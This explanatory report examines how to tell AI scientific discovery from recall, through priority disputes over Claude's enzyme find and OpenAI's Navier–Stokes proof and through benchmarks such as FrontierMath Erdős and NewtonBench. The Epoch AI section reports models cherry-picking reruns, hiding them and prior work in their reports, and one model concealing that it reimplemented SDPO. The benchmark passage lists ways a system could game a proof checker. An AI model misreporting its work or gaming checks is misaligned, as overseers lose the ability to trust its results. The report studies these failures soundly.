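The way Miotti picked the site made a mistake more likely. The agents had flagged many settlements, and he wanted one for which their search found no earlier report. Settlements can meet that condition because they are unknown or because the agents missed the publications about them. If archaeologists have already studied most of the settlements visible in the data, a site with no report found may well be one whose publications the agents missed. Asking specialists who had worked with the same lidar data would have been a better test than asking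 whether the site was in the register.

### What a forgotten solution is worth

Bubeck rightly pointed out in his original post about problem 339 that a published solution is of little use to a mathematician who doesn't know it exists and could spend months on the same problem. The Decoder considers GPT-5 especially valuable where the literature is scattered or authors use different terms for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly thought at the time that the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches.

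Bloom also wanted his list to help people find old solutions. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", and some of those solutions were years old. By the time Quanta Magazine published its article in 2026, the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The solved total is therefore a poor measure of recent discoveries, but each old solution added saves others from attempting the problem again.

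A claim to have found an existing solution in the literature is much easier to check than a claim to have found a new one. Anyone who understands the subject can read the paper and see whether it answers the question. To confirm that a solution is new, a researcher has to search a literature that may describe the same idea in different words, and can never be sure the search was complete.

A rediscovery can also be evidence of ability. MatterGen, for example, generated known crystals that it had not seen in training. Estrada-Belli's map likewise confirms that the agents had identified a real settlement, not a natural hill. Aletheia's four rediscoveries would also be evidence of mathematical ability if contamination could be ruled out.

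Feng and colleagues object that people who claim AI is accelerating science often count the time a model saves when it succeeds, but not the time experts spend on wrong answers or on searching for earlier work. In their own study, experts had to go through 137 wrong answers and 50 answers to unintended questions to get 13 useful ones. Feng and colleagues expect this ratio to improve.

AI systems can do some of the searching themselves, with mixed results. Aletheia had already identified problem 333 as solved when Barreto and Price announced their proof, so a model's literature search could have prevented that mistake. Miotti's agents also searched the literature but missed a paper published only a year earlier. A search that finds no earlier solution therefore doesn't establish that a result is new.

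## Disputes over unpublished work

A thorough enough literature search can find a forgotten remark in an old paper, but not a result that exists only in a dissertation draft, a private chat or a conversation at a conference. If an AI company announces a discovery and a scientist claims to have made it first, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the company's system or staff had come across the scientist's work. Two such disputes began in September 2026, one over an enzyme in viruses and the other over the equations of fluid flow.

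### Four ways to reach the same result

A scientist who discusses unpublished findings with a chatbot may contaminate the training data of a later model. This can happen only if the chatbot's developer trains on such conversations, the scientist's settings allow it, and the conversation took place before the model's training data cutoff.

A system can also retrieve the work while looking for an answer, for instance from a thesis on a university website or a folder someone has shared with it. A complete log of the run would record the retrieval.

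Hearsay is harder to trace because it leaves no record in the training data and appears in the log only if someone writes it into the prompt. An employee who hears that a rival is close to solving a problem with a certain method can tell the system to try that method without having read any of the rival's work. Suppose experts consider 20 methods equally promising and only one works. A system that tries them one at a time in random order needs 10.5 attempts on average, but only one with the hint. The rumor may even be why the company spends money on the problem.

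Finally, both sides may have made the discovery independently. People in the same field read the same papers, use the same databases and, increasingly, work with the same AI models.

A close match between two results is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, especially if both describe something in nature. Two teams that examine the same stretch of viral DNA should report the same sequence. A shared detail that the DNA doesn't determine, such as an odd mistake about where a gene begins, would be more suspicious. Mathematicians have more freedom in how they build a proof, so comparing two proofs step by step can reveal more about copying than comparing two descriptions of a DNA pattern.

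### The enzyme with repeats

On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a new biology laboratory and its first result. The company wrote that its model Claude had found an enzyme system "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

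ART consists of an enzyme and, next to the enzyme's gene, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic's claim to novelty is that Claude appears to be the first to have noticed the partner gene and the repeats. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial system whose row of repeats stores the sequences that guide its cutting enzyme, and which biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

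Zhang Mengran (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, reported in China's Science and Technology Daily that about 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours after a single prompt asked them to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. The agents narrowed about 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the system as new for human review.

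Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules when one such virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew the system. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, which relays an interview with the New York Times, reports that the team had studied ART and related molecules for four years without publishing its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had partly drawn on his team's work. He also decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a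 summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Recul, citing a CNN interview, reports that Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account and called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". But he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. By October, he found it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

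Anadolu Ajansı quotes Anthropic as replying that the company knows of no published work that had described ART, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that the molecular biology team has no access to users' conversations.

The first part of the statement is consistent with Mestre's account, since he had not published. The second would rule out his original suspicion, but its scope is unclear. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train new models on conversations from personal accounts whose owners allowed it, so the denial can't be true of every Claude model and every user unless that plan changed. The company may have meant only Mestre's conversations, or only the model that made the discovery. Anadolu Ajansı quotes the statement in Turkish, and the original may have been more specific.

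The third part rules out biologists at Anthropic reading Mestre's chats. They could still have heard about the work from colleagues, as anyone in a small field might, though Mestre has not alleged this. Their general expertise could also have shaped the search. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so what these scientists know could have influenced the model before anyone wrote the prompt. Such use of ordinary expertise would not be misconduct, but it would make a prompt with little detail weaker evidence that the system worked alone.

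The strongest published evidence for Anthropic's account comes from the session transcripts. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the transcripts show Claude recognizing the unusual repeats by examining the DNA directly. They attribute this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If the transcripts are complete, they are good evidence that the agent did not simply look up the answer.

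The model's internal signals are weaker evidence about whether it was trained on Mestre's drafts. A model that had learned from those drafts that these enzymes have interesting neighbors would still have to read the DNA, and the same signals would presumably respond to the repeats. The agent's literature search can't settle the question either, because Mestre's work was not in the literature.

Independent discovery is the most likely explanation on the public evidence. The repeats are visible in the sequence if one looks in the right place, biologists have known since CRISPR that such patterns can be important, and the agents examined thousands of candidates. Nobody has produced positive evidence that Mestre's conversations played a part. Even so, his claim to have seen the pattern first could well be true. Anthropic's page, last modified on October 28, still called the system "novel" in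 its title.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. A famous problem, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that blowup is possible when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it.

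The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had unpublished work on a related problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work, Live Science reports. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the two had done part of it with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and say the work may have influenced the model's output without credit.

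OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster gave Codex in the two months before the announcement could not have influenced its model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports a broader denial of any ties to other research.

Both sides accept that the proof is correct and that Buckmaster used OpenAI's tool, but they disagree about what people at OpenAI knew when they chose the problem and the method. The denial about Codex is plausible, because two months is a short time to collect conversations and train a large model on them. It is also easy to check, because showing that the model's training data ended before the first relevant prompt would confirm it. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI heard about the method, because an employee can mention a rumor in a prompt to a model that has already been trained.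 Only the broader denial addresses that allegation, with each side relying on its own word.

Both sides also have commercial interests, since Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI and either company would gain from credit for the proof. Voss reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published an open letter on September 11 criticizing AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of mathematical understanding. The letter shows how seriously leading mathematicians take the problem, but their standing gives them no special knowledge of what OpenAI's staff had heard.

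On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that blowup can occur without any outside force. This is a stronger result than blowup with a smooth force, because a force of zero is also smooth. Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), along with a similar result by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

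The new proof makes it more credible that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a serious method in September. It can't show how much of that method they had by September 8, because they had ten more weeks to work and could read OpenAI's proof during that time. Earlier drafts with reliable dates would be better evidence, particularly if they contained unusual choices that also appear in OpenAI's proof.

### Which records would settle the disputes

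Most of the evidence that could settle these questions probably still exists, but it is split between the scientists, who have their drafts and copies of their own conversations, and the companies, which have the training data, the run logs and their employees' messages.

| Question | Enzyme system | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the result first? | Dated drafts of Mestre's dissertation and analyses | Dated drafts and code from Buckmaster and Alpöge |
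| Could the model have learned it from conversations? | Mestre's account settings, the dates of his chats about the repeats, and the end date of Mythos 5's training data | The same information for Buckmaster's Codex prompts and OpenAI's model |
| Did the agents retrieve it during the run? | Complete logs from all 950 agents | Complete logs from all 10,000 agents |
| Did staff pass on what they had heard? | The original prompt, any trial runs, and messages about why the team chose these enzymes | The original prompt, any trial runs, and messages about why OpenAI chose the problem and method |

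If Mestre first described the repeats to Claude after Mythos 5's training data ended, the model can't have learned about them from his conversations. If he described them earlier and his settings allowed training, it could have, and someone would have to search the training data for the conversations and paraphrases of them to find out.

Logs are useful only if they are complete. According to Zhang, the enzyme search used about 210 million tokens (words or parts of words), far too many for a person to read but easy for a program to search. An excerpt can show that an agent noticed the repeats by reading DNA, but not that no other agent had been given a hint or that nobody had tried the search before with a more specific prompt. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the most informative part of the log might be the initial prompt. If it named the method, the 88 hours measure how long the agents needed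 to carry it out. If the agents tried many methods and settled on this one themselves, a rumor about the method matters much less, although it could still explain why OpenAI attempted the problem.

The two sides could let a neutral expert compare the records in confidence, so that neither Mestre's drafts nor a company's training data would have to become public. The expert could establish priority from the scientists' files alone, but would also need the company's files to establish independence. The records would still not include employees' private conversations, so even a thorough investigation might not rule out that the company learned of the work by word of mouth.

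Scientists can prepare for such disputes without publishing early. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A scientist can post a draft's string publicly with a reliable date and keep the draft secret. If a dispute arises, they can release the draft, and anyone can recompute the string to confirm that the file existed on that date and has not changed since.

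A company could do the same with its prompt before a run and with its logs immediately afterward. It could also ask everyone involved to write down in advance which unpublished work on the problem they have heard about. These steps would make the record hard to change later. They would not reveal anything an employee chose to leave out, but they would give others a specific statement to test instead of a vague memory.

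### Credit and capability

Both results are correct regardless of how these disputes end. The disputes are about who deserves credit and what the AI systems did by themselves, and settling one question may not settle the other.

Suppose Mestre's drafts show that he found the repeats in 2024, and suppose Anthropic's agents found them independently in 2026. He would deserve credit for finding them first, even though Anthropic published first. The claim that nobody had noticed the repeats before would be wrong, but the evidence of Claude's ability would be as strong as it was on September 23. If Claude had instead learned about the repeats from his chats, the run would no longer be evidence that it could find such a pattern unaided.

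Even a fully independent find would support only a modest claim about ability. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, MIT Technology Review mentioned a biologist's widely shared post arguing that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, while the real discovery is working out what it does. Finkelstein likewise thinks the systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more impressed and called the work "genuinely intriguing". None of these judgments about the find's importance depends on whether Mestre made it first.

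A hint would weaken the claim about ability less in the Navier–Stokes case. Knowing which method a rival is using can save a lot of searching, but the agents would still have had to turn it into a complete proof that passes a computer check. Doing that in 88 hours for one of the most famous problems in mathematics would be extraordinary even if the method came from someone else. If there was a hint, OpenAI would owe Buckmaster and Alpöge credit for the method, and the run would be evidence that its system can carry out a very difficult proof, but not that it can find the right approach alone.

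## How to tell discovery from recall

The claim that an AI system made a discovery depends on four premises: the result is correct, nobody had found it before, the system had no access to the answer, and no person supplied the decisive step. If the first two are true, there has been a discovery, and the other two concern whether the system made it.

### Evidence for each premise

A computer-checked proof is the best evidence that a mathematical result is correct, but the check has to be set up carefully. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists ways a system could cheat. The system could prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the result as an axiom. The benchmark's checker therefore compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy.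 It allows only the three standard axioms of Lean, the proof-checking language, and rechecks the whole proof where the model cannot interfere. A proof that passes is correct for all practical purposes. It would also pass if the model had copied it from a journal, so the check is not evidence for any of the other premises.

Outside mathematics, a good fit to data is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language models propose formulas for real scientific data. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the scientific requirements only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

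The best evidence that a result is new is that specialists have tried hard to get it, would have published it, and know of no earlier version. A model's own literature search is much weaker evidence. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that the claim of discovery usually comes from the user, who announces a result as new after a language model reports that it could not find it by searching. Miotti's Maya site is an example.

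Novelty is also a matter of degree. Solutions to open problems often combine known techniques in new ways, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

Dates are the best evidence that a system had no access to the answer. If nobody knew the answer until after the training data ended, and the system worked offline, the system can't have recalled it. The end date must reflect all stages of training, including any later fine-tuning. A missing citation is not evidence that the system worked out the answer itself, and statistical tests for contamination are too unreliable to establish whether it had seen the answer.

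To show that people did not supply the decisive step, a team needs to publish its prompts, its failed attempts and how it chose the final answer. Mossel notes that many models carry summaries of earlier chats into new ones, so the transcript of a single chat may not be enough.

A partial hint can greatly raise a model's success rate. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) gave a model a material's elements, its required properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition hidden. With 16 tries per material, the model gave the exact chemical formula for 27.8% of the materials. They then added increasing portions of an explanation that a stronger model had written with access to the answer. The first quarter of the explanation did not help, but half of it raised the success rate to 56.4%, and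 all of it to 97.3%.

People can also contribute by choosing among a system's answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a small model produced several formulas for each problem and then picked one. Increasing the number of formulas from 5 to 20 improved the fit of the best formula by 4.5 points, but improved the fit of the one the model picked by less than 2. A scientist who picks the right one of 20 proposals may therefore be doing something the model can't.

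Announcements of AI discoveries often leave out this information. In a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance are often unclear.

### The argument from undisclosed training data

Mossel argues that outsiders currently can't tell whether language models reason from what they have read to new knowledge or reproduce other people's work without attribution, which in science is plagiarism. The same proof could support either account, depending on whether the training data contains something very similar. None of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, so Mossel concludes that claims that the models reason don't meet Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable.

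Mossel wants four things to be public for any discovery attributed to an AI system: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and responses. IBM's Granite models are a rare case where the first three are already public. Mossel also points out that developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.

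Discovery is hard to tell from recall without the training data when a problem is obscure. Nobody can tell, for example, whether Aletheia derived its counterexample to Erdős problem 397 or recalled it from an old competition. But a claim of discovery can still be refuted without that data. A single earlier paper refutes the claim that nobody had solved a problem, and critics found such papers for several of the Erdős problems. Most of a model's training data also exists outside the developer's files, the main exceptions being private conversations and text generated by other models.

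A suspicion of recall is often harder to refute than a claim of discovery. Even if experts search for an earlier solution and find none, one could still exist somewhere in the undisclosed training data. The more people who would have noticed such a solution, the less plausible this is.

Publishing the data would not settle every case either. Mossel acknowledges that an answer in a different formulation or language would be hard to find even with full access. If someone did find it, the model might still have worked out the result independently. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected source and see whether it still produced the result. Retraining would require the code and data on Mossel's list and would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

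Some of Mossel's examples support a different conclusion from the one he draws. AlphaTensor is a DeepMind system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and other researchers later showed that standard search methods could find some of its algorithms. Their result makes the system less impressive, but it doesn't show that AlphaTensor retrieved the algorithms from anyone's work. Mossel also cites a finding that models do much worse on school mathematics problems when the names or numbers change. That is good evidence that those models relied on familiar wording, but weak evidence about how a later model solved a problem with no published solution.

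### A result with no known precursor

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, four months after Mossel's paper, is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Known algorithms were faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis was that this was unavoidable.

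On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

No earlier refutation of the hypothesis is known, and it is hard to see how one could have gone unnoticed. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, so anyone who had refuted it earlier would have had good reason to publish. Specialists also studied the new proof closely, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

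It is therefore very unlikely that the models recalled a complete solution. They may still have relied heavily on known techniques, and people simplified the proof quickly, which suggests that it was within human reach. The simpler explanation for why two companies' models found the result in the same month is that both had become good enough at about the same time, though a skeptic could argue that both had learned from the same forgotten source. Anthropic's date is ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so if it is right, Claude can't have copied the announcement. Someone at one company could still have heard about the other's work, and the evidence that people gave no decisive help comes mainly from the companies themselves.

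### Problems that are still open

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on unsolved problems under controlled conditions. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the problems from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He had criticized the use of his list as a benchmark because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and required only simple changes to well-known techniques. For this test, he chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Most had received a lot of attention from mathematicians, which makes a forgotten solution less likely.

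A model must prove or disprove each of the benchmark's 68 conjectures in Lean, with one attempt per conjecture and limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The other four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it eventually resolved five of the 68. One was a 1931 question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, and the model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how large the numbers in such a set must be. The computing for the five resolutions cost more than $220,000, including the failed attempts.

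The repeated attempts are further evidence against simple recall. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that it used three different arguments. It proved another in all four attempts, also with three arguments. A model reproducing one memorized proof would probably have given the same argument each time. GPT-6 Astra's two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, but this doesn't establish recall, since a model can also reach the same argument twice by reasoning.

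Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, so the low score doesn't mean that models can solve only 3% of open problems. Writing the proof in Lean adds to the difficulty, since a model may have to rebuild standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers, so neither a company's choice of successes nor an expert's taste determines the set.

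A test based on open problems also becomes less useful as those problems are solved. Later models may learn the solutions in training, so a fair comparison has to leave the solved problems out.

### Unpublished problems with sealed answers

Open problems may be impossibly hard, so a model's failure on one reveals little. *First Proof* (2026) instead used ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but not yet published. The organizers posted the answers online in encrypted form and announced they would release them on February 13, 2026. Posting the encrypted file in advance prevents anyone from changing the answers to match a model's output.

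The organizers regarded the first batch as an informal experiment. They gave the public a week to work on the questions, so they could not control how much people helped the models. They ran the second batch of tests themselves between March and June 2026, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic teams, which combined publicly available models with additional software.

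Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems in the second batch received at least one passing grade across four systems, so no single system necessarily solved seven. Thirty referees assessed the 39 submitted proofs, two or three per proof, without knowing who had produced them. They also judged whether the proofs cited earlier work accurately, which a Lean check can't do.

The gap between 70% on First Proof and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is mostly due to difficulty. First Proof's problems all had fairly short proofs that someone had already found, while the Erdős problems had resisted experts for decades. Neither percentage measures how much a model relies on recall.

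Sealing the answers prevents a model from learning the mathematicians' proofs, but someone else may have published a similar argument in another context. Because the mathematicians already knew the answers, a correct proof is evidence of the model's ability, not a new theorem, though the proof itself could be new if it differs from theirs.

### A recent method withheld from the model

Outside mathematics, a test can use a discovery published after a model's training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports such a test. It used SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a 2026 method for training language models in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, had to invent a training method that did better than an existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of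 GPU time and no internet access.

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their work in their reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which is the familiar error of choosing the best of several test results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Both reports also barely acknowledged earlier work, although the models' reasoning showed that they had relied on it.

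Before Owen and Bye finished, newer models came out that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it. It never mentioned SDPO in its report, but the log showed that it had searched the provided code for that name. Without the log, readers might have mistaken its method for an independent discovery. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several poor results.

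None of the models fully matched the original method, including those that knew about it. A model that fails this test may therefore have the right idea but be unable to make it work. The test also covers only one method, which is a very small sample. The AI company Prime Intellect had a similar result when it ran models on a different research task without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful changes all resembled published ones.

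### An unpublished finding whose parts were in print

Most of the information needed to guess a finding can be available before the finding is published. In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues tested it by asking how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, which they had already worked out but not published.

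These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to enter new bacteria. Penadés's team had found that the pieces can use tails from different viruses and so reach different bacterial species. The system took about two days to propose several explanations, and it ranked this one first.

New Scientist then reported that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which explained that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The unpublished part was that the DNA could also take tails from viruses outside its own cell. Penadés told the magazine that the system had put together parts that had all been published separately.

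The system therefore probably did not recall the finding itself, but it had a much smaller step to take than early reports suggested. The researchers had also chosen the question and supplied the most relevant paper. The result is good evidence that the system can combine published facts into a correct hypothesis, but we can learn little from one case about how often it does so.

### Models with missing knowledge

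Another way to rule out recall is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive because no text from before 1911 contains the theory.

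It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model meant to learn only from text written before 1911. A scanned book from 1900 may have an introduction from 1960, and if a modern model writes the examples used to teach the pre-1911 model to answer questions, those examples may contain modern ideas. The people who write the prompts also know the answer, and just asking whether gravity might be a property of space and time would be a very large hint. The pre-1911 model also has much less text to learn from than a leading model normally does, so failure could simply mean that it was too weak.

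Researchers can instead try to remove specific knowledge from a modern model. In principle, this keeps the model's general abilities, but it is hard to verify that the knowledge is gone. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that had supposedly been removed. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts, even though the retraining facts gave no information about them.

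Even with a perfect method of removal, researchers would have to decide how much to remove. A theorem leaves traces in textbooks, in papers that use it and in results derived from it. The model may reconstruct the theorem from these traces if only the theorem itself is removed, but removing everything related to it may also remove the tools needed for a proof. A rediscovery after removal is convincing only if there is separate evidence that the answer was gone.

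### Altered laws of nature

A model can't recall a law that someone has just invented. NewtonBench, which Huang and colleagues describe, changes familiar equations and has models work out the new ones from simulated experiments. In one example, gravity weakens with the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then reduces the force to about 35% of its original strength, instead of the 25% under Newton's law, so a model that recites that law gets the wrong answer.

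Huang and colleagues used less familiar laws from current research. For each of 118 problems, they took a published formula, added new terms and built a simulator that followed the altered law. The models chose which experiments to run and then had to state the law.

To measure recall, Huang and colleagues first gave the models only the names of the input and output quantities, with no data. All 14 models could reproduce the published formula for 11 of the problems, and none could do so for 46. The models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time on those 11 problems, compared with 61% on the 46. Some of this difference may arise because less familiar formulas are also more complicated.

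The models recovered the complete altered law, including its new terms, about 12% to 13% of the time, however well they remembered the published version. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, every model recovered the published form but none found the complete altered version.

Models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini never recovered the complete law, while GPT-6 recovered it in 42% of the problems and in 39% of those whose published formulas no model remembered. This is good evidence that GPT-6 can often infer a new relationship from data when it has no formula to recall.

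However, the altered laws are not completely new. Huang and colleagues wanted them to be physically plausible, and one variant added a term for how the ground absorbs earthquake waves over distance. Seismologists already use such terms, so a model could guess one from its general knowledge. The tests also specify which quantities matter, and identifying those is often a large part of the discovery in real research.

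### Which premises the tests support

The tests that have produced results differ in which of the four premises they support:

| Test | Correct? | New? | No access to the answer? | No decisive human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes, checked by computer | Very probably | Yes, unless a forgotten solution exists | Yes, the procedure is automatic |
| First Proof, second batch | Judged by referees | No, the contributors had proofs | Yes, unless someone published a similar proof | Yes, the organizers ran the systems |
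| Epoch AI's withheld method | Measured by experiment | No, people had published the method | Yes for the older models, no for the newer ones | Yes, the models worked alone |
| AI co-scientist | Matched the team's own findings | No, the team already knew | Only for the unpublished part | Unclear, the team chose the question and supplied a key paper |
| Altered laws | Compared with the known equation | No, the researchers wrote the law | Yes for the exact law, but not for its parts | Yes, though the researchers chose the quantities |

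Only tests on open problems can produce a result that is new to everyone. The other tests measure whether a system could have made a discovery if people had not made it first. Because their answers are known, a failure is easier to interpret.

### How training data affects discoveries

Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled part of what their models learned, then counted how many unseen answers the models got right. They were interested in facts that occur exactly once in the training data, because a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate uses such facts to estimate how much is still missing. For example, if a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 10 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 10%.

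In earlier theoretical work, Kalai and Vempala used the same rule to explain why language models make false statements. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the world it learned from, it has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must also come from these unseen statements. They assume that a small group of them is plausible enough to be worth guessing.

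Their theory sets an upper limit on how often a model's output should be a discovery:

discovery rate ≤ *β* × (*m* + *c* + *s*)

Here *m* is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, *c* measures how far the model's probabilities are off, *s* allows for chance in the training sample, and *β* is the probability that the most likely of the plausible guesses is true. If *m* is 20%, *β* is 50%, and *c* and *s* are negligible, at most 10% of the output can be discoveries. The theory also implies that the model can't avoid false guesses. If each plausible guess has between a 20% and a 50% chance of being true, the model will make between one and four false guesses for every discovery.

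Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on entries from the Materials Project, a public database. They used training sets of equal size and varied from 0% to 100% the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. The training data came from a November 2024 version of the database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They counted only an exact match with the recorded formula as a discovery.

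With 16 tries per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when none of its training examples had a unique combination of elements, 22.5% when half did, and 27.8% when all did. The same upward trend appeared with both models and in a second task, predicting which change to a stretch of DNA would produce a desired activity.

A more varied training set might explain the improvement, so Uzunoglu and colleagues ran another experiment that kept the number of different element combinations at 5,000. Discoveries still increased with the share of examples whose combination occurred only once. This doesn't completely isolate the effect, because the other combinations had to occur more often to fill the same 10,000 training examples. When 40% of the examples were unique, each of the other 1,000 combinations appeared six times, compared with twice when none were unique.

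When the models were trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, the number of discoveries no longer rose with the share of unique examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to less accurate probabilities, as their theory predicts.

"Discovery" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. A formula can be new to a database but old in the literature, as Cr₂MoO₆ was, and the models may have learned some of the formulas before the experiment began. But Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the test materials were less predictable to the original models than the training materials were, and 72.3% of the test materials had a combination of elements that was absent from the new training data. Any earlier knowledge would also have been the same in every version of the experiment, so it could have raised all the scores but would not easily explain the 6.5-point difference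 between them.

The model also got some answers right with little information. When it received only the list of elements, it found the exact formula for 13.9% of the materials within 16 tries, compared with 27.8% when it had all the information.

When Uzunoglu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same version of the database it had trained on, the model produced more correct new formulas, but also more false ones, as the share of unique training examples increased. It could not produce only the correct ones, so someone would still have to test its proposals.

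## Which audits have caught errors

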